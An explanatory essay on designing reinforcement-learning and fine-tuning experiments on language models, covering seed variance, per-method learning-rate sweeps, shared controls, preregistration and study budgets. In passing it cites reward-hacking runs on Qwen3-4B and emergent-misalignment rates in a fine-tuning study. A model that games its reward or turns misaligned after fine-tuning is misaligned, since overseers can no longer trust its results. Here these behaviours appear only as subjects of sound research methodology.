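In reinforcement learning papers, "seed" can refer to the random seed for training or for evaluation. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied the evaluation seed in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They tested nine finished reasoning models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points on mathematics tests. Scores varied most on small tests such as AIME 2024, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. They recommend at least ten evaluation runs on such tests.

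Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model. Most showed no significant improvement over it. DeepScaleR did improve, but scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 instead of the 43.1% its developers reported. Different hardware also changed some scores by up to 8 points. Since they tested only one trained copy of each model, their results don't show how much repeating the training would change the score.

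Newer work has repeated the training, and average accuracy usually varies by about a point or less:

- In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 49.5% to 50.2% over six mathematics tests. On AIME 2024 alone, they ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%.
- In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of a 35B agent succeeded on 46.8% to 48.8% of tasks.
- In *WinDOM* (2026), three runs that trained a 2B model to find items on a screen differed by at most 0.9 points on any test.

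Small gains can still reverse from one seed to another. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version on AIME problems, using three seeds. With one attempt per problem, the modified version scored 1.0 point higher than GRPO with one seed and 0.1 and 0.5 points lower with the other two. The main experiment used the seed that gave the 1.0-point gain. With 256 attempts per problem, the modified version scored higher with all three seeds.

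Stable accuracy does not imply stable safety behaviour. An average is a poor summary of all-or-nothing results like those of the reward-hacking runs on Qwen3-4B, so a paper should show the result for each seed separately.

Repeating large runs is expensive. Comparing two conditions with five seeds each takes ten runs, which would cost $600 at the reward-hacking study's $60 per run but about $276,000 at DeepSWE's price. A group with a fixed budget will often learn more from five small runs than from one large one.

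### A learning-rate sweep for each method

Comparing two methods fairly requires a separate learning-rate search for each. LoRA's best rate is usually about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both puts at least one at a disadvantage. In more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants of LoRA, He and colleagues found that results depended more on the learning rate than on other settings. With well-chosen settings, ordinary LoRA matched or beat most of the variants designed to improve on it.

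The search also has to be equally thorough for both methods. Alderete and colleagues cite earlier work in which the better of two models depended on how many settings the researchers tried for each.

Testing six learning rates in every part of Drake and Eberstadt's central comparison would increase the number of runs from 40 to 240 and, at the prices above, the cost from $600 to $3,600. A cheaper plan is to test six rates once per method, on one starting model and one dataset, which adds 12 runs and $180. This plan assumes that the best rate is the same for the other starting model and dataset.

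Researchers should choose the learning rate using loss on held-out examples of the training task, not the behaviour they are studying. At rank 64, Drake and Eberstadt found misalignment rates from 0.6% to 5.1% across three learning rates, so a researcher who chose the learning rate by misalignment could have chosen the result. Choosing by loss only partly solves this problem, because misalignment also changed as the loss fell. The paper should therefore report the behaviour at more than one learning rate.

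### Cheaper designs and their risks

Small models are useful for finding bugs, checking the grader and narrowing the range of learning rates. They are less reliable for deciding whether an effect exists, since emergent misalignment was nearly absent in the 7B and 14B Qwen models.

Researchers can also take a learning rate from a smaller model or from another method, using the tenfold rule. The rule is an average, and differences in LoRA's scaling factor or the length of the run can shift the best rate. Researchers can test the predicted rate, a third of it and triple it, which takes three runs instead of six. If the lowest or highest of the three works best, the search has to continue in that direction.

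Stopping weak runs early saves the most money in reinforcement learning, but it can discard runs that would have caught up. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports programming scores between 7.3% and 73.2% after one pass over the data, mostly because some runs had learned the answer format sooner. After five passes, their scores were similar. Stopping early would also miss behaviour that appears late. It is safer to stop only runs whose loss has clearly diverged.

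Several conditions can share one control group. Four treatments with five seeds each need 40 runs if each has its own control, but only 30 if they share a control with ten seeds. The extra control seeds matter because unlucky seeds in a shared control distort every comparison. Sharing works only if the control uses the same method and settings as the treatments, so a LoRA control cannot be used for full fine-tuning runs.

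Using the same seeds in both conditions can reduce noise without extra runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning methods on a 1.5B model this way. The new method's gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, which gives a standard error of 0.10, compared with 0.44 if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. Sharing seeds reduces noise only if a seed affects both methods in similar ways, and three pairs are too few to establish that.

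A written plan, fixed before the first run, prevents researchers from adding seeds until a result looks significant or dropping those that don't fit. It also makes failed predictions visible. Of the eight predictions that Drake and Eberstadt recorded in advance, three held, one held in part, and four failed or found no support. But a plan can also commit researchers to a bad setting. The learning rates that Alderete and colleagues first specified for the encoder were bad for LoRA. A good plan therefore includes a learning-rate search and the rule for choosing the final rate.

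### The cost of the whole study

The budget for a study follows from one formula:

total cost = cells × seeds × sweep points × cost per run + failed runs + evaluation

A cell is one combination of model, dataset and method, and its sweep points are the learning rates tested in it. If costs differ between methods, the researcher applies the first part to each method separately and adds the results.

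For Drake and Eberstadt's central comparison with six learning rates, this gives:

- LoRA: 4 × 5 × 6 × $6 = $720
- Full fine-tuning: 4 × 5 × 6 × $24 = $2,880

If failed and trial runs together cost as much as the planned ones, they add $3,600. One GPU-hour of evaluation for each of the 240 models adds $720, bringing the total to $7,920. Testing the learning rates only once per method reduces the planned runs to 52 and the total to about $1,700.

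The allowance for failed runs is the least certain part of the formula. If trial runs and failures took over 90% of the total, as they did in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the cost before evaluation would rise from $780 for the 52 planned runs to about $9,000.
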